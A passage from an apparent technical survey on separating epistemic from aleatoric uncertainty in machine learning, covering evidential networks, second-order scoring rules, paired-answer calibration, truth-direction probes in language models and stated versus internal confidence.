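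The figures also depend on how the forecaster uses its belief. Hofman and colleagues propose a variant in which it draws a forecast at random from its second-order distribution instead of always giving the mean. Under the logarithmic score, this raises the epistemic part for the unfamiliar coin from 0.28 to 0.72 bits, although knowledge about the coin has not changed. The ranking of beliefs by epistemic uncertainty is more stable than the size of the figures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) shows that, for any strictly proper rule (one under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score), the epistemic part based on the mean forecast is zero only when the belief is a single point, and never falls when the belief spreads out around the same mean.

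### Sets of probabilities

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that a system treats as possible, without weights showing which are more likely. For the tested coin it might contain the biases from 0.43 to 0.57, and for the unfamiliar coin every bias from 0 to 1. Hofman and colleagues call a learner that uses credal sets a Levi agent, after the philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended basing decisions on such sets.

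One of their reasons for considering sets is that a uniform distribution over one quantity is usually not uniform over another. Beta(1,1) spreads belief evenly over the coin's bias p, so it gives a probability of one half to p being below 0.5. The chance of two heads is p², so the same belief gives a probability of one half to that chance being below 0.25. A bettor who claims to know nothing about the coin therefore has a definite opinion about pairs of tosses. The set of all biases from 0 to 1 avoids this problem because it also allows the chance of two heads to be anything from 0 to 1.

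A common measure of epistemic uncertainty for a credal set is the gap between its highest and lowest entropy. The gap is 1 bit for the unfamiliar coin, because the set includes both a fair coin and a two-headed one, and about 0.014 bits for the tested coin. However, someone has to choose where the set ends, and within it a bias of 0.43 counts the same as a bias of 0.5, even if the evidence favours 0.5. A very wide set also hardly responds to evidence, which is the inertia problem described earlier. Hofman and colleagues report that nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to split the total uncertainty of a credal set into two parts.

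A probability box is a related representation for a numerical quantity, such as the number of days until a machine part fails. For each number of days, it gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the part will have failed by then, such as 0.1 and 0.4 for 30 days. A wide gap between the bounds means the distribution itself is in doubt, whereas bounds that are close together but rise slowly over many months mean the time of failure varies by chance.

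### Why single outcomes do not reveal the second layer

An ordinary classifier learns good probabilities because its loss is a proper scoring rule. Evidential deep learning tries to extend this to uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The network outputs the parameters of a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities. This is a Beta distribution with two parameters if there are two classes, or a Dirichlet distribution if there are more. The network trains on the same single outcomes as an ordinary classifier. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) sorts sixteen such methods into two groups. One group averages the loss over all the probabilities in the second-order distribution, and the other computes the loss of the distribution's mean.

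The coins show the flaw in both. The table gives the expected logarithmic loss, in natural logarithms, for three reports about a coin whose true bias is 0.5.

| Report | Loss averaged over the distribution | Loss of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 1.000 | 0.693 |
| Beta(100,100) | 0.696 | 0.693 |
| Certainty that the bias is 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Averaging the loss over separate forecasts penalises spread as if it were error. The logarithmic and Brier losses are convex, so the loss of an average forecast is never higher than the average loss of the separate forecasts. A network can therefore lower its loss by claiming certainty, however little data it has seen. After a single toss that lands heads, the report with the lowest loss is that the coin certainly always lands heads. Scoring only the mean forecast removes this pressure, but reports with the same mean then get the same loss,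 so the spread that a network ends up with depends on its starting weights and the details of the optimiser.

In 2022, Bengs and colleagues proved a theorem about the first problem. They set two minimal conditions for a second-order loss. First, the reported uncertainty should on average never rise as data accumulate, and should fall at some point. Second, with unlimited data, the report should converge on certainty about the true probability. They considered a learner that sees repeated tosses of one coin and finds the report with the lowest total loss. For any convex loss, averaging fails the first condition, because the best report is a single point at every sample size.

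Many evidential methods try to prevent this collapse by adding to the loss a penalty equal to a constant λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the report from a uniform distribution. Two further theorems cover this penalised loss, under mild conditions that the Brier and logarithmic losses meet. If λ is too large, the report never converges on the true bias, and if λ is too small, it is certain from the start. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that there could be values of λ in between that neither theorem covers.

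For the logarithmic loss, a direct calculation closes this gap. Suppose the penalty applies to every toss and a share h of the tosses have landed heads. The penalised loss is then lowest at

Beta(1 + h/λ, 1 + (1 − h)/λ)

With λ = 0.1 and half the tosses heads, this is Beta(6,6). That is the right belief after ten tosses, but the network would also output it after ten million, because a fixed penalty in effect treats every sample as 1/λ tosses. Setting λ to one divided by the number of tosses would restore ordinary Bayesian updating, but then the designer supplies the amount of evidence, which the network was supposed to provide. Bengs and colleagues make the same objection to letting λ shrink with the sample.

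Their simulation is weaker evidence than the theorems. At λ = 1, the entropy of the report for a fair coin fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000, where 0 bits means certainty and about 10 means a uniform distribution. A fixed penalty on every toss should have kept the entropy nearly constant, but the simulation appears to apply the penalty once to the whole sample, which comes close to Bayesian updating.

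### What the impossibility result rules out

These theorems concern particular losses, but *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) gives a more general result. No loss that depends only on the report and a single outcome can make an honest report of the second-order distribution the unique best choice for every forecaster. Suppose one forecaster believes Beta(1,1) and another believes Beta(100,100). Both expect heads half the time, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. If reporting Beta(1,1) were the only best choice for the first forecaster, it would also be the only best choice for the second, who would have to misstate their belief to get the lowest expected loss.

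The formal theorem for classification covers two cases. In the first, the loss is almost continuous and is lower for whichever report gives the actual outcome a higher mean probability. In the second, the loss is sometimes lower for a report that gives the outcome a *lower* mean probability, which can happen when the loss penalizes certainty. The loss in this case must also meet a condition on how it treats the different classes. Some losses fall under neither case. A parallel theorem covers the prediction of numbers, and its second case includes deep evidential regression, a widely used method.

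The theorem, as worded in the January 2023 preprint, is slightly too strong. It states that no loss in the first case can be proper. With two outcomes, the Brier score of the mean is a counterexample. It meets the conditions, and an honest report gets the best expected score, as does every other report with the same mean. The paper's conclusion claims only that there seems to be no *strictly* proper loss, and the argument from the two forecasters supports this weaker claim without any conditions on the loss.

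The result therefore covers only the incentives from a loss that compares one report with one outcome, not training on probabilities themselves or on several outcomes for the same question. It does not rule out a network tracking how much evidence it has. It also does not apply to a Bayesian calculation, which gets its second-order distribution from a prior and the data instead of from a reward for reporting it. Bengs and colleagues conclude that second-order learning has to be Bayesian, so the choice of prior will always affect the answer.

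### Testing evidential networks

A network could in principle behave better than its loss requires. To check this, Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential networks with a reference distribution. They drew a new training set from the same source, trained an ordinary network on it, recorded its forecast for each input, and repeated this 100 times. The spread of the forecasts shows how much they depend on which training set was drawn. Jürgens and colleagues argue that an evidential network should come close to this distribution, though they do not claim that the distribution is the one true measure of epistemic uncertainty.

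In the main simulation, the input was a single number, and the true probability rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and then fell back. The evidential networks had the same hidden layers as the ordinary ones and learned from 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. With averaged loss and no penalty, their outputs indicated near certainty, and their parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Adding a penalty widened the output range, but it remained far from the reference, especially where there were no training data. When the loss used only the mean, repeated runs on the same data gave very different amounts of uncertainty. Varying the penalty strength between 0 and 0.5 did not bring the results noticeably closer to the reference.

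Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples as a whole, which λ fixes in advance. Their theorem on penalised training is weaker than the simulation suggests. It shows only that, for any data source, the report differs from the reference for some penalty strength and some input. This leaves open whether a well-chosen penalty could come close on a given problem. Many uses of evidential networks, such as flagging inputs that look unlike the training data, need only a ranking. A network can rank inputs well even when its numbers have no absolute meaning, and Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains the good results in such tasks.

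### Ensembles and paired answers

Ensembles provide another way to obtain the second layer. The forecasts of an ensemble's networks for one input serve as a sample from a second-order distribution, which a single network can then learn to copy. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) points out that this copying, known as distillation, uses a different objective from the one in the 2023 theorem, because it compares the network's output with a target distribution rather than an outcome. The network can therefore learn to copy the distribution accurately, but the copy can be no better than the ensemble. If all the networks miss the same pattern, their forecasts will agree and the ensemble will show little uncertainty.

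Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, change the data instead. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict both, letting it see the first while it predicts the second. They compare this to a student who copies from a neighbour, which helps only if the student does not already know the answer. A model that already knows the true probabilities gains nothing from seeing one answer before predicting another. If seeing answer y raises the model's probability for y, the size of the increase reveals the epistemic variance:

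V(y) = P(y) × (P(y again | y) − P(y))

The formula holds for both coins. Seeing one head raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.667 for the unfamiliar coin, an increase of 0.167, and multiplying that by 0.5 gives 0.083. For the tested coin the probability rises only to 0.5025, which gives 0.0012. These are the epistemic parts of the variance split, and both can now be learned from outcomes alone. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when it is second-order calibrated, that is, when it reports both the mean and the variance of the true probabilities across the cases it cannot distinguish. The impossibility result does not apply, because the loss compares the report with two outcomes of the same question.

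The test used small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so that the share of people choosing each label could stand in for its true probability. A harder version added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's predicted error variance with the actual squared error of its probabilities.

| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
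|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Best network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder version of the pictures, but its members disagreed no more than they had on the originals. The network trained on pairs closely predicted its own average error on both versions, and it classified the original pictures as accurately as the ensemble did.

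Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with true statements in many wordings. An answer can then have a low probability because the model is uncertain about the fact or only because the fact can be worded in many ways. Their confidence score divides the probability of an answer by its probability after the model has seen it. A wording with a 5% probability both times scores 1, while a guess at the digit that goes from 5% to 50% scores 0.1. Filtering by this score kept more answers, with fewer false ones, than filtering by answer probability or by agreement among samples. The score sometimes failed badly on malformed answers, reaching around 10,000 when a calibrated model's score could not exceed 1.

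*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the method from two answers to any number k. Its example is a model that gives a 50% chance that a bone in an X-ray needs a cast. Either every such scan is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly do not, and the model can't distinguish them. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. Two opinions per scan separate the cases, because doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones. Two answers per question are enough for the variance split, and k answers recover the first k moments of the distribution (its mean, its variance, and so on). Recovering the full distribution takes many more answers, since with two classes the guaranteed error shrinks only as 1/√k.

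The guarantee makes no assumptions about where the data come from, but it applies to groups of cases, not to one particular scan. It describes how the true probabilities vary among all the cases to which the model gives the same report. It also requires more than one answer for the same input, which can't always be collected. Health outcomes, the example Ahdritz and colleagues give, happen only once per patient. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) applies pair prediction to numerical answers and confirms that, with one answer per input and no assumptions about the data, a model can estimate only the total uncertainty.

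*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a check that works with single outcomes. Suppose a model gives a mean of 50% to two equal-sized groups of cases, with a wide distribution for one group and a narrow one for the other. If the event happens in 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, the model looks calibrated overall but is wrong about both groups. The paper calls a model epistemically calibrated if the mean of each distribution it reports matches how often the event happens among the cases given that distribution. This check can expose a misleading second layer, but it uses only the means, so a model can pass even if all its spreads are the wrong size.

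### Ambiguity and language models

A question to a language model can also be ambiguous, and researchers disagree about whether the resulting uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how the same formula, mutual information, can be given opposite labels. In the standard split, it measures disagreement among models and counts as epistemic. Hou and colleagues instead use it to measure disagreement among answers to several clarified versions of a question, and it counts as aleatoric because the ambiguity lies in the question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) rewords the question without clarifying it. It labels disagreement between wordings epistemic and the average spread of answers within each wording aleatoric.

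The coin, the birthday and the capital of Georgia from the earlier sections show how these labels can diverge. Suppose that clarifying or rewording either of the first two questions doesn't change the distribution of the model's answers, and that only a clarification settles the third.

| Question | What is missing | Label from clarified versions | Label from reworded versions |
|---|---|---|---|
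| How will this fair coin land? | nothing anyone could know | 1 bit, epistemic | 1 bit, aleatoric |
| When is Adam Kalai's birthday? | a fact | 8.5 bits, epistemic | 8.5 bits, aleatoric |
| What is the capital of Georgia? | which Georgia is meant | 1 bit, aleatoric | 1 bit, aleatoric |

Neither method distinguishes the coin question from the birthday question, although only the birthday is worth looking up. Clarification does pick out the question about Georgia, so it is useful for deciding when to ask the user a question. Rewording measures how sensitive a model is to phrasing, which is a real weakness of language models, but it does not detect ignorance that is the same under every phrasing.

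*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) leaves the question unchanged and infers the source of uncertainty from the set of answers. The content of the answers can carry information that their probabilities do not. For example, Tbilisi and Atlanta can both be correct answers to an ambiguous question about the capital of Georgia, but three different dates for one man's birthday can't all be correct, which suggests that the model doesn't know the date.

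Other researchers want to drop the two-way split for language models. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) that the classical definitions contradict each other in open-ended conversation, where a later message can resolve what the first one left unclear. The paper proposes three sources of uncertainty: ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge, and randomness in how the model picks its words. The question about Georgia then has its own category, but chance in the world, such as the coin, has no obvious place.

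Paired answers would separate the coin from the birthday, since two people who know the date will agree on it, while two tosses often differ. For Georgia, the result depends on how much context the people answering have. If they see only the question and each guess which place it means, their answers will vary as coin tosses do, and the model's uncertainty will count as chance. If both know who asked and why, their answers will agree, and the same uncertainty will count as ignorance.

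## Whether models represent truth, falsehood and the lack of an answer

Researchers study a network's internal signals by examining its activations, and most began with the difference between true and false statements. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues found, without using any labels, a direction that tracked the right answer by giving "yes" and "no" answers to the same question opposite scores. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's hidden states. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed in the same year that a linear probe can make this classification, and that a direction fitted to statements on one subject can work on another. Researchers call such a vector a truth direction.

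A probe with thousands of weights might create such a direction itself. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fitting four kinds of probe to Llama-3.1-8B on statements about animals. All four perfectly separated new true statements from false ones. When the network had random weights, their AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, so the structure they found comes from the model's training.

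The wording of the statements could also reveal whether they are true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that uses only short word sequences. After training on comparisons of numbers, the probes correctly labelled 97% of statements about Spanish–English translations, and the wording classifier 49%. Transfer from "larger than" statements to "smaller than" statements was much weaker. The probe for a model with 13 billion parameters labelled only 7% of the "smaller than" statements correctly, and the probe for a model with 70 billion labelled 55% correctly.

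### Negation and other logical forms

Negation causes the same reversal. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) fitted a direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The direction's AUROC was 0.98 on new affirmative statements but 0.08 on statements containing "not".

In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained such failures with two directions instead of one. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The hidden state is then roughly

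h = m + t × g + t × s × q

where m is an average and g and q are fixed vectors. The product t × s is 1 whenever the two names in the statement belong together, as they do in both "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is not in Latvia". So g is a direction for truth, and q is a direction for whether the names match. The difference between true and false statements is 2(g + q) for affirmative statements and 2(g − q) for negated ones. If q is longer than g, these two differences point in partly opposite directions, and a probe fitted to affirmative statements gets negated ones backwards. Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 between them. A direction that combined the two reached an AUROC of 0.95 on negated statements.

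The balance between the two vectors appears to change from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes fitted to simple facts separate true from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. Between layers 4 and 10, however, the same probes label true negated facts as false and false ones as true. They classify both kinds correctly only in the middle layers. One explanation is that early layers represent whether the names in a statement match, and later layers incorporate the word "not".

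Researchers disagree about why probes fail on negated statements. According to Bao and colleagues, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann blamed the probing methods. Bao and colleagues instead attribute the failures to the models, because the same four probes did better on more capable ones. They fitted the probes to affirmative statements on six topics, then tested the probes on negated versions of those statements. The probes failed on every topic for Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and probed each model at only one layer, so the choice of layer may explain some of the failures.

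Bao and colleagues also tested how well probes trained on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B transfer to other tasks. The probes did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", though on three topics they did worse with "or". They also worked on exam questions and trivia, including answers the model had written. Putting wrong answers to other questions earlier in the prompt made almost no difference.

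The probes also transferred to questions about a supplied passage, which makes it less clear what the direction represents. The right answer to such a question is the one that agrees with the passage, even if the passage is false. The direction may therefore track agreement with whatever information the model has, from its training or from the prompt.

### How a truth direction can arise

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that truth matters for prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat.

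One test of the idea used a one-layer network and artificial data. Each example has four tokens containing a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. After "France, Rome, Churchill", a network that detects the error can spread its probability across the possible attributes. A network that doesn't detect errors has to give "British" about the same probability whether or not the first attribute is correct. If there are many possible attributes, detecting errors reduces the average loss on the last token by the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ, which is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 but only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

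The trained network retrieves the attribute that belongs to each subject and the subject that belongs to each attribute, and subtracts the tokens it has actually read. In simplified form, "France, Rome" adds this vector to the hidden state:

−France + Italy + Paris − Rome

For "France, Paris", the corresponding terms, −France + France + Paris − Paris, cancel out, so the hidden state is shorter after a true statement. The next operation, layer normalisation, rescales every hidden state to the same length. This enlarges the other contents of a short state, including the retrieved fact about Churchill, and the network becomes more confident in "British". After a false statement, the leftover terms take up part of the length and the prediction is less confident. Normalisation also makes true and false statements linearly separable. In the trained networks, linear classifiers did no better than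 chance before this step.

With ρ at 0.99, the network memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. Small language models trained on pairs of English sentences also memorised the facts first and developed a truth direction later. When every training example was true, networks with all weights trained developed no truth direction, since there were no errors to detect.

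The evidence from real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that 2.1% of the events with definite labels were labelled false, and that two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. "The talks did not take place" can be a true sentence about an event labelled false, so the figures do not show that false claims cluster together.

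Tests on Llama-3-8B support the idea more directly. The probability of the correct last word in a factual sentence was about 4.5 times lower when two false sentences came before it than when two true ones did. Steering the model along the mean difference between true and false statements tended to raise that probability again, so its truth direction can affect its answers. Ravfogel and colleagues do not claim that large models compute this direction in the same way as their small network.

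### Frequent errors

In the artificial data, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that most often follows it. This definition gives the wrong result for the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brain. If most of the training text on the subject repeats the myth, the network will retrieve "ten per cent", so the false statement will match and the correct one will look like an error. A probe fitted to ordinary facts would score the myth as true, so looking inside the model would not reveal the mistake.

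Real text may offer some protection. People also write articles debunking the myth, and texts that repeat it may contain other errors, so a model could learn to associate it with unreliable sources. The artificial data cannot be used to measure this effect, because their errors are random and no false attribute becomes common. Bao and colleagues expect truth probes to detect the overlap between what people widely believe and what is true.

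### Three classes instead of two

A probe with only two classes, true and false, has no class for a statement the model knows nothing about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) traces this and two other problems to assumptions behind earlier probes.

They first reject treating truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one axis, because this forces every statement towards one end or the other. They also object to treating a dataset's labels as the model's own knowledge. An atlas shows that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for classifying it as false. Finally, they question reading only the last token, often a full stop, since the signal may appear at the word that completes the claim and fade afterwards.

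Their alternative defines three classes by thresholds. A statement is true for the model if its probability given the model's knowledge is at least ζ, and false if the probability of its negation given that knowledge is at least ξ. If both probabilities are below their thresholds, it is neither true nor false for the model.

Sorting statements into true, false and neither does not necessarily require more than one axis. If the probabilities of a statement and its negation had to add up to 1 and both thresholds were 0.7, a single number would be enough, with "neither" covering everything between 0.3 and 0.7. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject that constraint, so a model can have little support for either the statement or its negation. But their definitions have no class for conflicting evidence, and a statement with support of 0.8 on each side would count as both true and false. Their list of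 statements with insufficient support includes contested claims, which merges disagreement with ignorance.

### How the three-class probe works

The sAwMIL probe builds on the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes. It uses multiple-instance learning, treating the hidden states of all the tokens in a statement as a "bag". A bag is positive if at least one of its tokens carries the signal, and nobody has to label which one.

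For the probe that detects truth, true statements are positive bags and all others are negative. The first stage fits an SVM to give every token in a negative bag a score of −1 or lower. For a positive bag, it constrains only the average score. In a bag of eight tokens, the target is an average of at least −0.75, which is the average when one token scores 1 and the other seven score −1.

In the second stage, this SVM scores every token in the positive bags. The highest-scoring tokens get a positive label if they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens get a negative label. The third stage fits an ordinary SVM to the relabelled tokens. The procedure produces three probes, each separating one class from the other two, and another model converts their scores into probabilities for true, false and neither.

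Conformal prediction then decides whether to give a label or abstain. For each candidate label, it computes

(1 − (probability of this label − highest probability of any other label)) / 2

With probabilities of 0.8 for true, 0.15 for false and 0.05 for neither, the result is 0.175 for true and 0.825 for false, where a lower value means stronger support. The method compares each value with those of the correct labels in a separate set of statements, and rejects any label whose value falls in the highest tenth. If exactly one label remains, the probe outputs it, and otherwise it abstains. The remaining labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, as long as new statements resemble those in the separate set.

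This guarantee concerns the dataset's labels, not the model's knowledge. Since sAwMIL also learns from labels taken from databases, it only partly addresses the objection about Bissau.

### What the experiments found

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Seven had only general pretraining, and nine were also trained for chat. The three datasets contain 22,655 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About half the statements are negated. The "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

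The table shows how well the probe classified statements, averaged over the 16 models and without abstention. The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing.

| Probe fitted to | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

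The probe transfers well between subjects, particularly from words to cities. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer for each model and pair of datasets. In Vicidomini's experiments with 45 pairs of statements, choosing the best layer gave an average AUROC of 0.59 even when the labels were randomly swapped. This choice should inflate the figures less here, since each test set has more than 1,700 statements.

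Two-class probes often confidently labelled the "neither" statements as true or false, even when conformal prediction allowed them to abstain. An ordinary three-class SVM on the last token came closer to sAwMIL, but sAwMIL did better in 46 of the 48 model-dataset combinations. Asking the models directly was less reliable, because many of them chose one label too often and small changes to the instructions could alter the results.

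Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used steering to test whether the directions affect output. They moved the hidden state along each direction just before the word that completes a claim, and compared the change in the log-probability of the correct word with the change for a random word of the same length in tokens. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL's truth direction, 0.41 for the direction from Bürger and colleagues' method, and 0.16 for a simple difference of means.

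Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that sAwMIL's directions for truth and falsehood are far from opposite, and concluded that models do not represent the two as opposite ends of one axis. This inference is weak, because the probe's design can produce the same result even when truth and falsehood are exact opposites. Suppose true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 2), where the second coordinate might record only that a name is unfamiliar. An SVM that separates true statements from all the others will use the direction (2, −1), and one that does the same for false statements will use (−2, −1). The cosine between these directions is −0.6 instead of −1. Both of sAwMIL's directions also have to separate the word that completes a claim from the words before it, which gives them something else in common.

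### What a probe score of 0.5 means

Many probes compute a hidden state's distance s from a boundary and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + exp(−s)). A state on the boundary gets 0.5. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that this could mean either that the model is undecided or that the probe cannot find the information. For example, if a model stores the location of Riga along a direction at right angles to the probe's weights, that fact will not affect the score, and the probe can give 0.5 even though the model completes a sentence about Riga's location correctly every time.

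A probe score of 0.5 can mean that the model lacks the fact or that the probe failed to detect it. Calibrated scores are one proposed solution, but a probe that gives every statement 0.5 is also calibrated if half the statements are true. Telling the two cases apart requires other evidence, such as whether the model can complete the statement when asked. If it can, the probe missed the fact. If it can't, and other probes find nothing either, the model is more likely to lack the fact.

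### Missing support or unfamiliar names

The experiments with sAwMIL show that a probe can distinguish "neither" statements from true and false ones, but not what the probe detects. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented the names in these statements with a program that imitates the letter sequences of real names. They removed any that matched real names in databases or differed by only a letter or two from a name found in web searches. The letter sequences therefore do little to distinguish invented names from real ones, but the complete names are still new to the model. A probe could succeed by detecting unfamiliar names, even if the model has no signal for missing evidence. The probe's transfer between datasets does not rule this out, because all three datasets use invented names.

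Separating the two explanations requires statements of four kinds:

| | Familiar names | Unfamiliar names |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has evidence** | "Riga is in Latvia." | "Staakess is in Marbate," after a passage that states this |
| **The model lacks evidence** | "Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July." | "Staakess is in Marbate." |

The three datasets cover only the top-left and bottom-right cells. A probe that detects missing evidence should label both statements in the bottom row as neither true nor false, while one that detects unfamiliar names should give that label to the statements in the right-hand column. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation, and suggest testing with facts from after a model's training.

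*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a partial control by dividing "neither" statements into familiar ones about fictional characters and places and unfamiliar ones with invented names. The association in its title suggests that models do not treat all "neither" statements alike. But the fictional statements do not fill the bottom-left cell, because models are trained on plenty of text supporting statements such as "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street". These statements separate familiarity from real-world truth but not from evidence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates names in the same way but more cautiously describes the resulting statements as intentionally unfamiliar, not as a direct test of what the training data left out.

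### Real facts that a model lacks

Vicidomini's study, which uses real names throughout, pairs true and false statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and finds the direction along which their hidden states differ most. For 45 common facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B could reproduce, this direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC fell to 0.795 on CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, many of them obscure, and to 0.656 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Vicidomini concludes that true and false statements overlap where the model lacks the fact.

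The comparison between the two larger datasets only weakly supports this conclusion. Vicidomini describes CounterFact as material the model often knows, but the model completed only 64 of 200 prompts correctly. That count is a lower bound on how many of the facts it knows, since a model may know a fact and still continue the sentence another way. The analysis also does not sort the statements by whether the model knows the facts. Low separation on TruthfulQA could mean that the model has learned the misconceptions, which would group some false statements with the true ones.

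Results from 14 small models provide better support. Within the Qwen, Llama-3.2 and Granite families, models that completed more CounterFact prompts separated true from false statements better along this direction. The two Gemma models did not follow this pattern.

Even if the conclusion is right, overlap means only that the truth direction contains little information about these statements, not that the model marks them as unknown. Vicidomini suggests that the same axis can also show whether a model knows something, by how cleanly true and false statements separate along it. But measuring this separation requires a set of labelled statements, so it cannot show whether the model knows one particular fact. The position of a single statement cannot show this either. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that in Llama-3-8B, most statements about invented cities got scores typical of true or false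 statements, rather than scores in the gap between them.

### When a representation counts as a belief

A probe can separate true from false statements without showing that the model believes anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They argue that meeting only one is not enough.

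Accuracy requires the representation to match the facts reasonably often. Truth directions do this for simple facts, although the brain myth shows that a model could represent a false claim as true.

Coherence requires a model's beliefs to be consistent with each other. A representation that scores both "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is not in Latvia" as true is incoherent, and this failure appears in small models and early layers. In standard probability theory, coherence also requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad drop this requirement to allow for ignorance, though a wide second-order distribution could represent ignorance without dropping it.

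Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, and the evidence only partly supports this. The sAwMIL probe transfers between cities, medicines and words with some loss. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.64, while a full linear probe reached 0.84. The activations therefore contained information about truth that the single direction did not capture across such varied material.

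The criterion of use requires the representation to affect what the model does. Steering along truth directions can change the model's output, but a direction can pass this test and still fail on uniformity. For example, Bürger and colleagues' method had almost as strong an effect as sAwMIL but transferred poorly to other datasets. An effect on output also doesn't show that a direction represents truth, since the direction might instead track how likely the model is to keep an answer.

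Evidence is missing on whether models use a representation of the lack of an answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compare steering effects only for truth directions. One could test the "neither" direction by adding it to the hidden state for a familiar, well-supported fact, such as one about Riga, and checking whether the model abstains or looks for more information. If the direction encodes only the unfamiliarity of names, the model might instead treat Riga as an unfamiliar place.

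## Stated confidence and the internal estimate of being right

A truth probe classifies a finished statement, but before a model writes anything, it may also have information about how likely it is to answer a question correctly. Miao and Ungar studied how this internal estimate relates to the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. They conclude that the two lie in separate directions, so a model can have a good internal estimate of its accuracy and still state a poor one.

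### Three prompts and two probes

The study uses three prompts. The first asks the model to solve a problem and does not mention confidence. The second asks it to rate from 0 to 100, without solving the problem, how confident it is that it could. The third asks for a rating first and then a solution. The analysis uses the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model begins its reply.

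The first probe predicts empirical accuracy, the share of 50 sampled answers that are correct, from activations under the first prompt. At layer 21 of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, its score correlated with empirical accuracy at 0.80. The second probe predicts the stated rating from activations under the second prompt. On questions not used for fitting, R² (the share of the variation a probe predicts) reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence.

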